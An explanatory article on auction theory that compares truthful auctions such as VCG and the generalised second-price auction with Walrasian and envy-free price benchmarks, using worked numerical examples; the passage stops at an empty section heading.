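# Envy-free prices and Walrasian equilibrium as benchmarks for truthful auctions

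## What are market-clearing prices, envy-free prices and truthful auctions, and why compare them?

An auction is a rule that takes buyers' bids and determines who gets which goods and what each buyer pays. It is truthful if no buyer can gain by bidding something other than what the goods are worth to them. Market-clearing prices and envy-free prices come from an older model of trade without bids. In that model, the seller sets a price for every item, each buyer takes whatever they like best at those prices, and the question is whether everyone can be satisfied at once. Economists and computer scientists use these prices as a standard for judging truthful auctions, both for the value an auction creates and for the money it raises.

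The setting is one seller with a stock of items and several buyers. Buyer i attaches a value vᵢ(S), in money, to every bundle S of items, and only the buyer knows that value. Utility is quasilinear, which Procaccia (2026), in *The VCG Mechanism*, writes as value minus payment. Someone who gets a painting worth 10 and pays 6 has utility 4; someone who gets nothing and pays nothing has utility 0. (The assumption rules out tight budgets, and buyers to whom the last pound matters more than the first.)

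Welfare is the total value buyers place on what they receive. Payments don't count towards it, because the seller gains whatever the buyers pay. Revenue is the sum of the payments. If the person who values the painting at 10 buys it for 6, welfare is 10 and revenue is 6. Revenue cannot exceed welfare if nobody pays more than their bundle is worth to them.

### Truthful auctions

Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, in *Competitive Auctions*, call an auction truthful if each buyer does best by bidding their true value, whatever the other buyers bid. "Strategy-proof" and "incentive compatible" mean the same thing. A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid is not truthful, since a buyer with value 10 who expects no rival to bid above 6 should bid slightly more than 6.

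In the second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three buyers value the item at 10, 6 and 3 and bid those values, the first buyer wins and pays 6. That buyer would get the same result by bidding 8 or 50, but would lose the item, and a gain of 4, by bidding 5. The buyer with value 6 can win only by outbidding 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 6. A posted price is also truthful. If the seller announces a price of 5 beforehand, a bid only accepts or rejects that price, so no buyer gains by misreporting their value.

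Goldberg and colleagues prove the principle behind both examples for auctions without randomness in which each buyer wants one copy of the same good. Such an auction is truthful exactly when the price each buyer faces depends only on the other buyers' bids, and the buyer wins if their bid reaches that price. A buyer who faces a price t wants to win when their value is above t and lose when it is below, and an honest bid does that. Conversely, if two winning bids by the same buyer led to different prices, a buyer whose honest bid led to the higher price would gain by making the other bid instead. In a second-price auction, the price each buyer faces is the highest of the other buyers' bids. For auctions with randomness, Goldberg and colleagues require a lottery over truthful auctions, so that even a buyer who knew the lottery's outcome would bid honestly.

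With several different items the standard truthful auction is the VCG mechanism, which owes its initials to Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. It collects values for bundles, picks the allocation S with the highest total reported value W, and charges each buyer the loss that the buyer's presence causes the others:

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ(Sᵢ))

Here W₋ᵢ is the highest total value the other buyers could get if buyer i stayed away, and the bracket is the total value they get with buyer i present. Buyer i's value minus this payment is W − W₋ᵢ. Buyer i's report cannot change W₋ᵢ, so the buyer wants W, counted with their true value, to be as large as possible. An honest report makes the mechanism maximise that quantity.

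*Walrasian Equilibria* (Kesselheim, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three buyers with unit demand, who each want at most one item, value three items as follows.

| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Buyer 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The best allocation gives A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2 and C to buyer 3, for a welfare of 14. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would take A and buyer 3 would take B, for a total value of 7 instead of 4, so buyer 1 pays 3. Without buyer 2, the other two would get a total value of 12 instead of 11, so buyer 2 pays 1. Buyer 3 pays nothing because the other two would get the same total value without buyer 3.

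### Prices that clear the market

Instead of taking bids, a seller can set a price for each item, the same for every buyer, and charge the sum of those prices for a bundle. A Walrasian equilibrium (named after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras) is a list of item prices together with an allocation in which each buyer gets a favourite bundle at those prices, possibly the empty one, and every unsold item has price zero. If three buyers value a single painting at 10, 6 and 3, any price from 6 to 10 gives a Walrasian equilibrium in which the first buyer gets the painting. Below 6 at least two buyers want it, and above 10 nobody does.

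In Kesselheim's example, the prices 3, 1 and 0 clear the market. Buyer 1 gains 7 from A. Buyer 2 would gain 2 from either A or B and can take B, and buyer 3 would gain 1 from either B or C and can take C. The prices 10, 3 and 1 also clear the market, with every buyer paying full value. With unit demand, where each buyer wants only one item, there is always a cheapest list of clearing prices, in which every item costs no more than in any other such list, and a most expensive one. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) credits this result to Demange and Gale. The cheapest list here is 3, 1 and 0, which matches the VCG payments, as the cheapest list always does with unit demand.

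The main attraction of Walrasian prices is the first welfare theorem: the allocation in any Walrasian equilibrium has the highest welfare of all allocations. The proof is short. Let q be the equilibrium prices, S the equilibrium allocation and S* any other allocation. Buyer i has a favourite bundle, so

vᵢ(Sᵢ) − q(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(S*ᵢ) − q(S*ᵢ)

We can add up this inequality over all buyers. On the left, the prices paid sum to the prices of all the items, because unsold items have a price of zero. On the right, the subtracted prices sum to at most that amount, because S* assigns each item at most once. The total value under S is therefore at least the total value under S*. However, some sets of buyers have no Walrasian equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

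### Envy-free prices, in two senses

Suppose a seller has two copies of a book and two buyers, who value one copy at 10 and 1. To clear the market, the seller must charge 1 or less, which brings in at most 2. A seller who wants more revenue would charge 10 and sell only one copy. Both buyers would accept this outcome, since the first is willing to pay 10 and the second doesn't want a copy at that price. But the unsold copy now has a positive price, so the step in the proof that requires unsold copies to have a price of zero fails. Welfare is 10, compared with 11 if both copies were sold.

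Guruswami, Hartline and colleagues (2005), in *On profit-maximizing envy-free pricing*, require that consumers be "maximally happy with the outcome they receive given the pricing". Every buyer must therefore get a favourite bundle at the posted item prices, but items may stay unsold at a positive price. Envy-free prices always exist, because the seller can set every price higher than any buyer would pay. Guruswami and colleagues showed that finding the envy-free prices that earn the most revenue is APX-hard even when every buyer wants at most one item. Unless P equals NP, then, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best revenue on every input.

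There is an older use of the word. Foley and Varian, whom *Revenue Maximizing Envy-Free Pricing in Matching Markets with Budgets* (2016) credits with the idea, called an allocation envy-free if no buyer would swap bundle and payment with another buyer. For buyers who want a single kind of service, Devanur, Hartline and Yan (2012), in *Envy Freedom and Prior-free Mechanism Design*, write the condition as

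vᵢxᵢ − pᵢ ≥ vᵢxⱼ − pⱼ for all buyers i and j,

where xᵢ is buyer i's chance of getting the service and pᵢ the payment. This is a weaker demand. A buyer who has a favourite among all bundles on sale cannot prefer the particular bundle that a neighbour took, so envy-free item prices always pass the pairwise test. The converse fails, sometimes badly.

Monaco, Sankowski and Zhang's *Revenue Maximization Envy-free Pricing for Homogeneous Resources* gives a two-buyer example in which prices that let every buyer have their favourite purchase earn far less than an allocation in which no buyer envies another. In a version with numbers, the seller has 100 identical items, and each buyer values one item at 1.1 and any larger number k of items at k. At a price of 1 per item, each buyer prefers a single item, which leaves a gain of 0.1, while any larger purchase leaves none. The seller can raise the price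 to 1.1 and still sell one item to each buyer, earning 2.2. A price low enough to make the buyers want more than one item makes both want all 100, which the seller cannot supply, so envy-free prices can earn at most 2.2. If the seller instead sells each buyer 50 items at 1 apiece, revenue is 100. Each buyer would rather have bought one item, but neither envies the other because both have the same number of items at the same price.

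The literature uses "envy-free" for both conditions, often without noting the difference. Fiat and Wingarten's *Envy, Multi Envy, and Revenue Maximization* (2009) describes the pairwise version as "standard usage", although Guruswami and colleagues had used the word in the other sense four years earlier. From here on, "envy-free prices" means item prices at which every buyer can have a favourite bundle, and "pairwise envy-free outcome" means an allocation with payments in which no buyer would trade places with another.

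### Why revenue needs a benchmark

The benchmark for welfare is clear, because VCG maximises welfare whatever the buyers' values are. Choosing a benchmark for revenue is harder, as the case of a single buyer shows.

Suppose one item is for sale to a single buyer, who values it at either 1 or 10. A truthful auction can only post a price, perhaps a random one, because there are no other bids for the price to depend on. A price of 1 earns 1 in both cases, while a price of 10 earns 10 in one case and nothing in the other. No price is best in both cases. A seller who knew the probability of each case could choose the price with the highest average revenue, which is the approach of Myerson's theory of optimal auctions (1981). If the value is 10 with probability one fifth, a price of 10 earns 2 on average and is better than a price of 1. If that probability is one twentieth, a price of 10 earns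 only a half on average, so a price of 1 is better. Prior-free design uses no such probabilities. It asks for a guarantee on each input separately, so it needs a benchmark to compare the auction's revenue with.

Revenue can then be compared with the buyer's actual value. If the seller posts a price of 1 with probability 10/19 and a price of 10 with probability 9/19, expected revenue is 10/19 when the buyer's value is 1 and 100/19 when it is 10. Both are about 53% of the value. No other lottery over prices guarantees a larger share in both cases.

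The share of a buyer's value that a seller can guarantee shrinks as the range of possible values widens. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) considers a buyer whose value lies between 1 and h. The best lottery over prices puts probability ρ = 1/(1 + ln h) on the price 1 and spreads the rest over higher prices p with density ρ/p. From a buyer with value v, it earns on average ρ from the price 1 and ρ(v − 1) from the higher prices, a total of ρv, so the seller gets the same share at every value. That share is about 30% for h = 10 and approaches zero as h grows. The benchmark therefore has to be chosen carefully, because every truthful auction looks equally bad against one that is too strong.

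Pairwise envy-free outcomes are a suitable benchmark because envy-freeness only compares buyers within one input. Truthfulness constrains what an auction does across different inputs, since a buyer with value 10 could pretend to have value 1. As Devanur and colleagues point out, no truthful auction earns the most on every set of values, but each set of values has a pairwise envy-free outcome that earns the most among all such outcomes. For a lone buyer, that outcome charges 1 if the buyer's value is 1 and 10 if it is 10.

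### A floor and a ceiling

Market-clearing and envy-free prices can serve as benchmarks in two different ways, which affects how to interpret any claim that an auction "matches" or "falls short of" them.

An auction should earn at least the revenue from the lowest clearing prices, because competition among the buyers ought to secure it. If the painting sells for 4 when the runner-up values it at 6, the seller has turned away someone who would have paid more. The same holds for each item in Kesselheim's table, where the lowest clearing revenue is 4. If A cost 2 while B stayed at 1, buyer 2 would prefer A to B and bid up A's price. An auction that earns less than the lowest clearing revenue has a defect that needs explaining.

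The highest revenue of any pairwise envy-free outcome, called the envy-free optimal revenue (EFO), is a rough ceiling on what a truthful auction can earn. It is 10 for the painting and 14 in Kesselheim's table, where it equals the total welfare. Devanur and colleagues call it an "unattainable" first-best, so what matters is how far an auction falls short of it. No truthful auction reaches EFO on every input, but some exceed it on particular inputs. Suppose a seller has two copies of a book, and two buyers value a copy at 10 and 6. EFO is 12, from two sales at 6. Fixed offers of 10 to the first buyer and 6 to the second are truthful and earn 16, but the seller would need a lucky guess to choose them, and the same offers earn nothing when the values are 9 and 5.

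Researchers measure the gap with an approximation factor. An auction has factor b against a benchmark if it earns at least 1/b of the benchmark on every input, where revenue means expected revenue if the auction is random. Smaller factors are better, and 1 is perfect. The lottery over prices 1 and 10 has factor 1.9 against the buyer's value. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (2026) states its guarantees in the same form. Hartline prefers the reciprocal, a share between 0 and 1 where larger is better, so a factor of 4 becomes a share of one quarter. He notes that the choice is "a matter of convention only". The meaning of a factor does depend on the benchmark. On Kesselheim's three buyers, VCG earns 4, which equals the floor, while the ceiling is 3.5 times as large.

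## When does a truthful auction charge exactly the lowest market-clearing prices?

With unit demand, VCG payments always equal the lowest clearing prices, as in Kesselheim's three-buyer example, so VCG raises the minimum revenue possible at clearing prices. This suggests another way to run a truthful auction, by computing the lowest clearing prices and charging them. Unlike VCG, this auction stays truthful for buyers whose utility is not quasilinear.

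### The assignment market

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the model in 1971. There are n buyers and m different items, and buyer i values item j at vᵢⱼ. *Unit-Demand Bidders and Walrasian Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) defines a buyer's value for a bundle as the value of the best item in it, so a second item adds nothing. Housing is the usual example. The seller can also impose the limit, as in Britain's 2000 auction of mobile phone licences, which allowed each firm only one. Search advertising fits too, with the positions on a results page as the items.

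An allocation is now a matching of buyers to items. Suppose there are two items and three buyers.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 70 | 60 |
| Buyer 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Buyer 3 | 40 | 10 |

The best matching gives B to buyer 1 and A to buyer 3, for a welfare of 100. Buyer 1 values A more than anyone else does but doesn't get it, because buyer 3 places little value on B.

Let a and b be the prices of A and B. Buyer 2 must be content to win nothing, so a must be at least 30 and b at least 20. Buyer 3 must be willing to pay for A, so a can be at most 40. Buyer 1 must like B at least as much as A at these prices, so a must be at least b + 10. The clearing prices therefore form a triangle with corners (30, 20), (40, 20) and (40, 30). The lowest prices are 30 and 20, and the highest are 40 and 30.

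We have to prove that a lowest list exists, because one clearing list might have a low price for A and a high price for B, and another the reverse, with no clearing list as low as both on every item. This can't happen, and the proof uses the fact that any clearing prices clear the market with any allocation of highest welfare. This fact follows from the proof of the first welfare theorem. If the alternative allocation S* in that proof also has the highest welfare, every inequality there must be an equality, so each buyer's bundle in S* is also a favourite.

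Now take two clearing lists p and q and a best matching, and suppose buyer i's item in that matching is j. Keep the lower of the two prices for every item. For any other item ℓ,

vᵢ(j) − min(p(j), q(j)) = max(vᵢ(j) − p(j), vᵢ(j) − q(j)) ≥ max(vᵢ(ℓ) − p(ℓ), vᵢ(ℓ) − q(ℓ)) = vᵢ(ℓ) − min(p(ℓ), q(ℓ)).

So j is still a favourite, and the new list clears the market. The same argument with min and max swapped shows that taking the higher of the two prices for each item also gives a market-clearing list, so these lists form a lattice. In the example, the lists (35, 25) and (40, 20) produce (35, 20) and (40, 25), which are both in the triangle. Repeatedly taking the lower prices leads to a single lowest list, and repeatedly taking the higher prices leads to a single highest one.

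### Why VCG payments are the lowest clearing prices

In the example, buyers 2 and 3 would get a total value of 60 without buyer 1 but get 40 with buyer 1 present, so buyer 1 pays the difference, 20, for B. Buyers 1 and 2 would get 90 without buyer 3 but get 60 with buyer 3 present, so buyer 3 pays 30 for A. These are the lowest clearing prices. Gabrielle Demange in 1982 and Herman Leonard in 1983 proved that VCG payments always equal the lowest clearing prices with unit demand. Roughgarden's proof first shows that no clearing price can be below the VCG payment, and then that the VCG payments clear the market.

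Let M be the VCG matching, in which buyer i wins item j, and let q be any clearing prices. Let N be the best matching of the other buyers when buyer i stays away. Each other buyer k likes their item in M at least as much as their item in N:

vₖ(M(k)) − q(M(k)) ≥ vₖ(N(k)) − q(N(k))

When we sum this inequality over all buyers except i, the prices on the left add up to the total price of all items minus q(j), and the prices on the right add up to at most that total. So q(j) is at least the other buyers' total value under N minus their total value under M, which is buyer i's VCG payment.

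The other half uses a second way to compute a VCG payment. Roughgarden shows that the payment for item j equals the amount welfare would rise if the seller had a second copy of j. If buyer i wins j when there is one copy, some best matching still gives buyer i a copy when there are two. The other buyers then share one copy of every item, as if buyer i were absent, and their gain equals buyer i's payment. In the example, a second copy of A would add 30 by letting buyer 2 have one, and a second copy of B would add 20.

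Write p(j) for the VCG payment on item j, and suppose buyer i holds j but is tempted by ℓ. Give the seller an extra copy of ℓ, move buyer i to it, and let the others rearrange themselves over the original stock. Buyer i's move changes welfare by vᵢ(ℓ) − vᵢ(j), and the others gain p(j). The best use of the extra copy must do at least as well, so

p(ℓ) ≥ vᵢ(ℓ) − vᵢ(j) + p(j), which means vᵢ(j) − p(j) ≥ vᵢ(ℓ) − p(ℓ).

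Buyer i therefore doesn't prefer ℓ. The same argument covers a buyer with no item, with zero in place of vᵢ(j) and p(j). A second copy of an unsold item would add nothing, so unsold items have price zero, and the VCG payments clear the market. The theorem also shows that clearing prices always exist, because VCG produces them.

### What goes wrong with the highest prices

A seller might prefer to charge the highest clearing prices, which bring in 70 in the example instead of 50. An honest buyer 3 would then pay 40 for A and gain nothing. If buyer 3 instead claims to value A at only 31, the best matching stays the same, with a reported welfare of 91 against 90 for the next best, but the highest clearing prices fall to 31 for A and 21 for B. Buyer 3 then gets A for 31 and gains 9.

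The bidder gains nothing from the same lie when the seller charges the lowest clearing prices. Any claim above 30 wins A for 30, and any claim below 30 loses an item worth 40 to the bidder. Miyake proved in 1998 that a rule that always picks clearing prices is truthful only if it picks the lowest ones. A seller who insists on both clearing prices and truthful bids must therefore accept 50.

### Reaching the lowest prices by raising them

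In 1986, Demange, Gale and Sotomayor described an ascending auction that asks buyers only for their favourite items at the current prices, not for a full list of values. It relies on overdemanded sets. A set of items is overdemanded if the buyers who want only items in the set outnumber those items. An overdemanded set is minimal if it contains no smaller overdemanded set. *Minimum price equilibrium in the assignment market* (Zhou and Serizawa, 2019) gives the following steps.

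1. The auctioneer starts every item at its reserve price, here zero.
2. Each buyer names all their favourites at the current prices, where "nothing" can be a favourite.
3. If some set is overdemanded, the auctioneer raises every price in a minimal overdemanded set by one unit and returns to step 2.
4. If no set is overdemanded, the auction stops, and each buyer gets a favourite at the final prices.

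With the three buyers above, the auction goes through two phases.

| Prices of A and B | Buyer 1 wants | Buyer 2 wants | Buyer 3 wants | Minimal overdemanded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | A | A | A | A |
| 10 and 0 | A or B | A or B | A | A and B together |
| 30 and 20 | A or B | A, B or nothing | A | None |

At first only A's price rises. Once it reaches 10, buyers 1 and 2 would be just as happy with B, so A alone is no longer overdemanded, but three buyers are still competing for the two items. Both prices then rise together until buyer 2 is willing to leave.

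The overdemanded set must be minimal. At prices of zero, the pair of A and B is also overdemanded, since three buyers want nothing outside it. If the auctioneer began by raising both prices, they would reach 30 together before buyer 2 was willing to leave. Buyers 1 and 3 would still both want A, whose price would rise to 40, so the auction would end at the highest market-clearing prices instead of the lowest.

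The auction finds the exact lowest clearing prices if every value is a whole number of price steps, but it can miss them otherwise. Zhou and Serizawa give an example with steps of 1 in which buyer 1 values items A and B at 9.2 and 9.8, and buyer 2 values them at 9.1 and 9.6. The lowest clearing prices are 0 for A and 0.5 for B. But both buyers want B at first, and once B costs 1, both want A. They keep switching together, raising each price in turn, until both items cost 10 and nobody wants either.

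A second version of the auction avoids such runaways when utility is quasilinear. *DS 574 Algorithmic Mechanism Design Lecture #7 Worksheet* (Goldner, 2023) names it after Crawford and Knoer, who published a similar procedure for setting salaries in 1981. A buyer without an item bids for the one they would like best if every price were ε higher, and holds it provisionally. If another buyer held that item, that buyer loses it and its price rises by ε. The auction ends when no buyer without an item wants to bid. The final prices differ from the lowest clearing prices by at most ε times the smaller of the number of buyers and the number of items.

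Honesty has a slightly weaker meaning in an ascending auction, because buyers can react to one another as it runs. If everyone else names their favourites honestly, a buyer who bids as if they had different values gets what VCG would have given them for reporting those values, up to the size of the price step. Buyers can't gain by lying in VCG, so they can't gain by bidding this way either, up to the same error.

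### Buyers who are not quasilinear

Everything so far assumes quasilinear utility, which is doubtful for large purchases. Suppose a buyer has 50 in cash, borrows anything beyond that at 20% interest, and values A at 110 and B at 60. If B is free, the buyer would pay up to 50 for A instead. If B costs 50, the buyer would pay only about 42 more for A than for B, because the extra money is borrowed. *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences* (Morimoto and Serizawa, 2015) notes that licence prices in spectrum auctions often equal or exceed the bidders' annual revenues.

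They work with classical preferences over pairs of an item and a payment, which are defined by four conditions: paying less for the same item is better, any item is better than nothing at the same payment, preferences have no sudden jumps, and any change of item can be offset by some sum of money. Quasilinear preferences are a special case.

VCG takes a single value for each buyer and item as input, but a buyer with classical preferences has no such value. The natural substitute is the most the buyer would pay for the item rather than leave with nothing. Morimoto and Serizawa show by example that VCG is not truthful with this substitute. Buyer 1 would pay up to 9 for A or 10 for B, but would rather have A for 6 than B for 5. Buyers 2 and 3 are quasilinear. Buyer 2 values A at 3 and B at 5, and buyer 3 values A at 6 and B at 2. VCG gives B to buyer 1 for 5 and A to buyer 3 for 4. If buyer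 1 instead reports values of 8 for A and 5 for B, VCG gives buyer 1 A for 6, which buyer 1 prefers.

The outcome under honest bidding isn't efficient either. The seller could sell A to buyer 1 for 6, sell B to buyer 2 for 5 and pay buyer 3 a sum of 2. Revenue would still be 9, buyers 2 and 3 would be as well off as before, and buyer 1 would be better off.

Clearing prices only require each buyer to have a favourite at those prices, not a fixed value for each item. Demange and Gale proved in 1985 that a lowest list of clearing prices exists for all classical preferences. In the example, A costs 6, and B costs the amount that makes buyer 1 indifferent between buying B and buying A at 6, say 4. Buyer 1 takes A and buyer 2 takes B.

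Demange and Gale also proved that charging these buyers the lowest clearing prices is truthful, and that no group of buyers can make all its members better off by misreporting together. Morimoto and Serizawa's proof of this uses the fact that clearing prices are the lowest exactly when, for every set of items with positive prices, the buyers who have a favourite in the set outnumber the items in it. The prices 40 and 30 in the earlier example are not the lowest, because only buyers 1 and 3 have a favourite among the two items.

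Suppose a buyer lies and gains. This buyer already received a favourite item at the honest prices, so the gain must come from an item that the lie made cheaper. By the test, at least two buyers counted that item among their favourites at the honest prices. At least one of them is honest. Since a former favourite is now cheaper, this honest buyer must hold another item that has also become cheaper. At least three buyers had a favourite among these two items at the honest prices, so a third buyer must also hold a cheaper item. Continuing this way, there are eventually more such buyers than items, which is impossible. The argument does not require quasilinear utility, only that buyers prefer to pay less.

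Morimoto and Serizawa prove that, for classical preferences, the ascending auction ends at the lowest clearing prices if prices rise continuously. If prices rise in discrete increments, it can end far from them. Zhou and Serizawa construct an example with three buyers in which the lowest clearing prices are 0.5 and 20.4, but bidding in increments of 1 pushes the cheaper item's price up to 20. With quasilinear buyers, the error could not have exceeded 2. Zhou and Serizawa's Serial Vickrey process finds the exact prices in a finite number of steps. It introduces the items one at a time and asks buyers for the prices at which they would be indifferent between one item and another.

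### Is there any other truthful auction with these properties?

Morimoto and Serizawa prove that when buyers may have any classical preferences and outnumber the items, only the mechanism that sells at the lowest market-clearing prices meets four requirements. The auction must be truthful. It must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes some buyer better off without hurting another buyer or reducing revenue. It must be individually rational, meaning that no buyer ends up worse off than with no item and no payment. And it must never pay a buyer who gets nothing. For quasilinear buyers, a 1979 theorem of Holmström's had already singled out VCG, which is the same mechanism in that case.

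Earlier work left open the case with at least as many items as buyers. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2022) allow any number of buyers and let the seller value the items. In their setting, the only mechanism that is truthful, efficient and individually rational, and never pays buyers, charges the lowest market-clearing prices with the seller's own values as reserve prices.

Efficiency is demanding, and outsiders can't check it because it depends on private preferences. The February 2026 paper *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, by Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, replaces it with two conditions that are easier to check. For each of the paper's five axioms, the table gives a mechanism that violates only that axiom.

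| Axiom | Requirement | Mechanism that violates only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No buyer gains by misreporting | Charge the highest clearing prices |
| Individual rationality | No buyer is worse off than with nothing | Charge the lowest clearing prices plus an entry fee |
| Equal treatment of equals | Buyers with identical preferences are equally well off | Let buyer 1 take any item free, then charge the others the lowest clearing prices for the rest |
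| No wastage | Every item goes to some buyer | Never sell anything |
| No subsidy | No buyer's payment is negative | Charge the lowest clearing prices and pay every buyer a fixed sum |

If buyers may have any classical preferences, there are at least two items, and buyers outnumber items, the lowest-price mechanism is the only one that satisfies all five conditions. In this setting, the five conditions also imply efficiency.

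This uniqueness depends on the range of preferences that the seller allows for, and it fails if every buyer is quasilinear, as Tierney showed in 2016. *Strategy-proof multi-object mechanism design* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2017) describes a mechanism by Tierney for three items and five buyers that charges the lowest clearing prices except in one situation. The exception arises when four of the buyers value the items at (2, 3, 4), (2, 3, 0), (0, 3, 4) and (2, 0, 4), where 0 stands for a tiny positive amount. The lowest clearing prices are then 2, 3 and 4 whatever the fifth buyer wants, but the mechanism offers that buyer prices of 1, 2 and 3.

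The fifth buyer's discount depends only on the other buyers' reports, so the mechanism stays truthful. If the discount leads the fifth buyer to take an item, the others can make room, since all four are indifferent between buying and not buying at prices of 2, 3 and 4. All five axioms hold, and the seller earns 1 less than at the lowest clearing prices.

Income effects rule out such discounts, although Kazumura and his co-authors admit in the 2026 paper that "there is no intuition to explain the result". But their simplest case shows where quasilinearity matters. Three buyers would each pay up to v for either of two items, but their preferences differ at lower prices. The lowest market-clearing price is v for each item. Suppose the mechanism gives buyer 1 the first item for less than v.

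Suppose buyer 1's preferences change so that, holding this item at this price, buyer 1 wouldn't swap it for the second item even if the second were free, but when holding nothing, would pay more than v for the second item. Only a buyer with income effects can have both preferences. Truthfulness and no subsidy imply that buyer 1's outcome doesn't change. Another buyer, say buyer 2, gets the second item, and a similar change to buyer 2's preferences, with the two items swapped, doesn't change buyer 2's outcome either. Finally, suppose buyer 1 has the same preferences as buyer 3. Buyer 1 must still be better off than with nothing, and by equal treatment so must buyer 3, so they each get one of the two items. Buyer 2 then gets nothing, despite being willing to pay more than v for the first item. This contradicts their earlier result that no mechanism satisfying the axioms leaves a buyer worse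 off than the lowest clearing prices would.

Uniqueness also fails if all the items are identical, as Adachi showed in 2014, or if the seller can assume that buyers never care less about getting a better item as they become richer. It holds again, even for quasilinear buyers, if the seller requires pairwise envy-freeness instead of equal treatment. When every item is sold, no buyer gets a subsidy and losers pay nothing, any pairwise envy-free outcome is a Walrasian equilibrium. The price of each item is what its holder paid, and a buyer who envies nobody gets what they most prefer at those prices. By Miyake's theorem, a truthful auction must then charge the lowest market-clearing prices.

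When the items are identical, allowing subsidies adds few alternatives to VCG. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) studies truthful, efficient and pairwise envy-free auctions that may pay buyers out of the auction's profit. VCG is the only such auction unless the seller produces the items and production has at least three different marginal costs. Even then, VCG is the best such auction for the seller.

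### The most revenue, under certain conditions

The uniqueness result matters less to the seller than a revenue theorem in a 2017 paper by Kazumura and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2020. They prove that, for every set of preferences, the lowest-price mechanism earns at least as much as any other non-random mechanism that satisfies the five axioms. The theorem covers quasilinear buyers as well as classical ones and, unusually for a revenue result, doesn't depend on how likely different preferences are.

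The proof first shows that competition sets a lower bound on what a winner pays. Suppose buyer i gets item A, and another buyer j would choose A at price t even if everything else were free. Then i must pay more than t. If i paid t or less, i could report j's preferences and still get A at the same price, because under those preferences only a payment from the seller could make another outcome as good. Equal treatment would then require j to be just as well off without A, which would also take a payment from the seller. The no-subsidy condition rules out such payments.

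Suppose some mechanism leaves buyer 1 worse off than the lowest clearing prices would, at which buyer 1 gets, say, A for 30. Suppose buyer 1 instead reports being willing to pay barely more than 30 for A and almost nothing for any other item. By no wastage, somebody gets A. It can't be buyer 1, who would then have gained from a false report, so it is another buyer, who pays more than 30 by the fact about competition. This buyer is also worse off than at the lowest clearing prices, where A was available for 30. The same argument applies to this buyer, and then to another. Each of them must get an item at the lowest clearing prices, since individual rationality ensures that anyone who gets nothing there is no worse off under the mechanism. The chain eventually includes every buyer, but there are more buyers than items, so the supposition was false.

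Every buyer therefore does at least as well as at the lowest clearing prices, so nobody pays more for an item than its lowest clearing price. *Strategy-proof mechanism design with non-quasi-linear preferences*, by Sakai and Serizawa (2023), extends the theorem to any number of items.

The no-wastage axiom deserves the most suspicion because it prohibits reserve prices, the standard way for a seller to earn more than competition alone would bring. In an example from Kazumura and colleagues, three buyers value either of two items at 5, 4 and 1. The lowest clearing price is 1 for each item, so revenue is 2. If the seller withheld one item and ran a second-price auction for the other, revenue would be 4. The theorem therefore shows only that the lowest clearing prices earn the most among truthful auctions when the seller must sell everything.

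They argue in defence that many sellers are in that position. Unsold public assets cause controversy, and governments often put them up for sale again, so bidders have little reason to believe a reserve price is final. For example, India's 2016 spectrum auction left many blocks unsold, and the government was due to auction them again. Many real auctions have no reserve price. An unsold item is also visible to everyone, unlike an inefficient allocation.

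Kazumura and colleagues report a result from Skreta (2015) that weakens the argument about commitment. In Skreta's model of a single-item auction, the seller can't commit to future rules and has a limited number of periods in which to sell. The seller's best plan still takes the same form as with full commitment, and the item can still be unsold at the end. So difficulty in committing doesn't by itself make reserve prices pointless. The argument works better for a government that has a duty to allocate its licences than for a private seller who cares only about money.

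How much revenue such a seller gives up depends on the distribution of values. Suppose buyers are quasilinear, there are at least twice as many buyers as items, and all values are independent draws from one distribution that satisfies a standard regularity condition. Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Yan proved in 2012 that VCG then earns on average at least half as much as the best truthful and individually rational auction, even if that auction uses reserve prices. They also showed that VCG with one extra buyer per item earns at least as much on average as the best auction without the extra buyers.

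## What do envy-free prices show about search advertising auctions?

The ad positions on a search results page form an assignment market, because each advertiser wants at most one. A search engine could therefore use VCG and charge the lowest clearing prices. Google and Microsoft have instead sold search ads through the generalised second-price auction (GSP), which is not truthful. Envy-free prices give a range for what GSP can earn, with VCG revenue at the bottom.

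### The rules

An advertiser pays only when a user clicks on the ad. Suppose position s gets xₛ clicks an hour whoever occupies it, and a click is worth vᵢ to advertiser i in any position. The position is then worth vᵢxₛ to that advertiser. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, by Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, contains an example in which two positions get 200 and 100 clicks an hour and three advertisers value a click at 10, 4 and 2.

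Overture introduced the first search ad auctions in 1997 and charged advertisers their own bids. In the example, advertiser 2 can secure a position by bidding 2.01. Advertiser 1 then needs to bid only 2.02 for the top position, advertiser 2 responds with 2.03, and the bids never settle. In February 2002, Google adopted the generalized second-price (GSP) auction, which ranks advertisers by bid and charges each one, per click, the bid of the advertiser below.

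If everyone bids honestly under GSP, advertiser 1 pays 4 for each of 200 clicks and advertiser 2 pays 2 for each of 100, so revenue is 1,000. Under VCG, advertiser 1 would pay 600, because its presence deprives advertiser 2 of 100 clicks worth 4 each and advertiser 3 of 100 clicks worth 2 each. Advertiser 2 would still pay 200, so revenue would be 800.

Nobody gains by lying in this example, but that depends on the click numbers. Suppose the second position gets 199 clicks instead of 100. If advertiser 1 bids honestly, it gains (10 − 4) × 200 = 1,200. If it bids 3, it drops to the second position and gains (10 − 2) × 199 = 1,592. GSP charges 4 for each of the 200 clicks in the top position, although the second position offers 199 clicks at 2 each. VCG would charge 4 for the one extra click and 2 for each of the others, so advertiser 1 would pay 402 in total and have no reason to lie.

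### Which bids can last?

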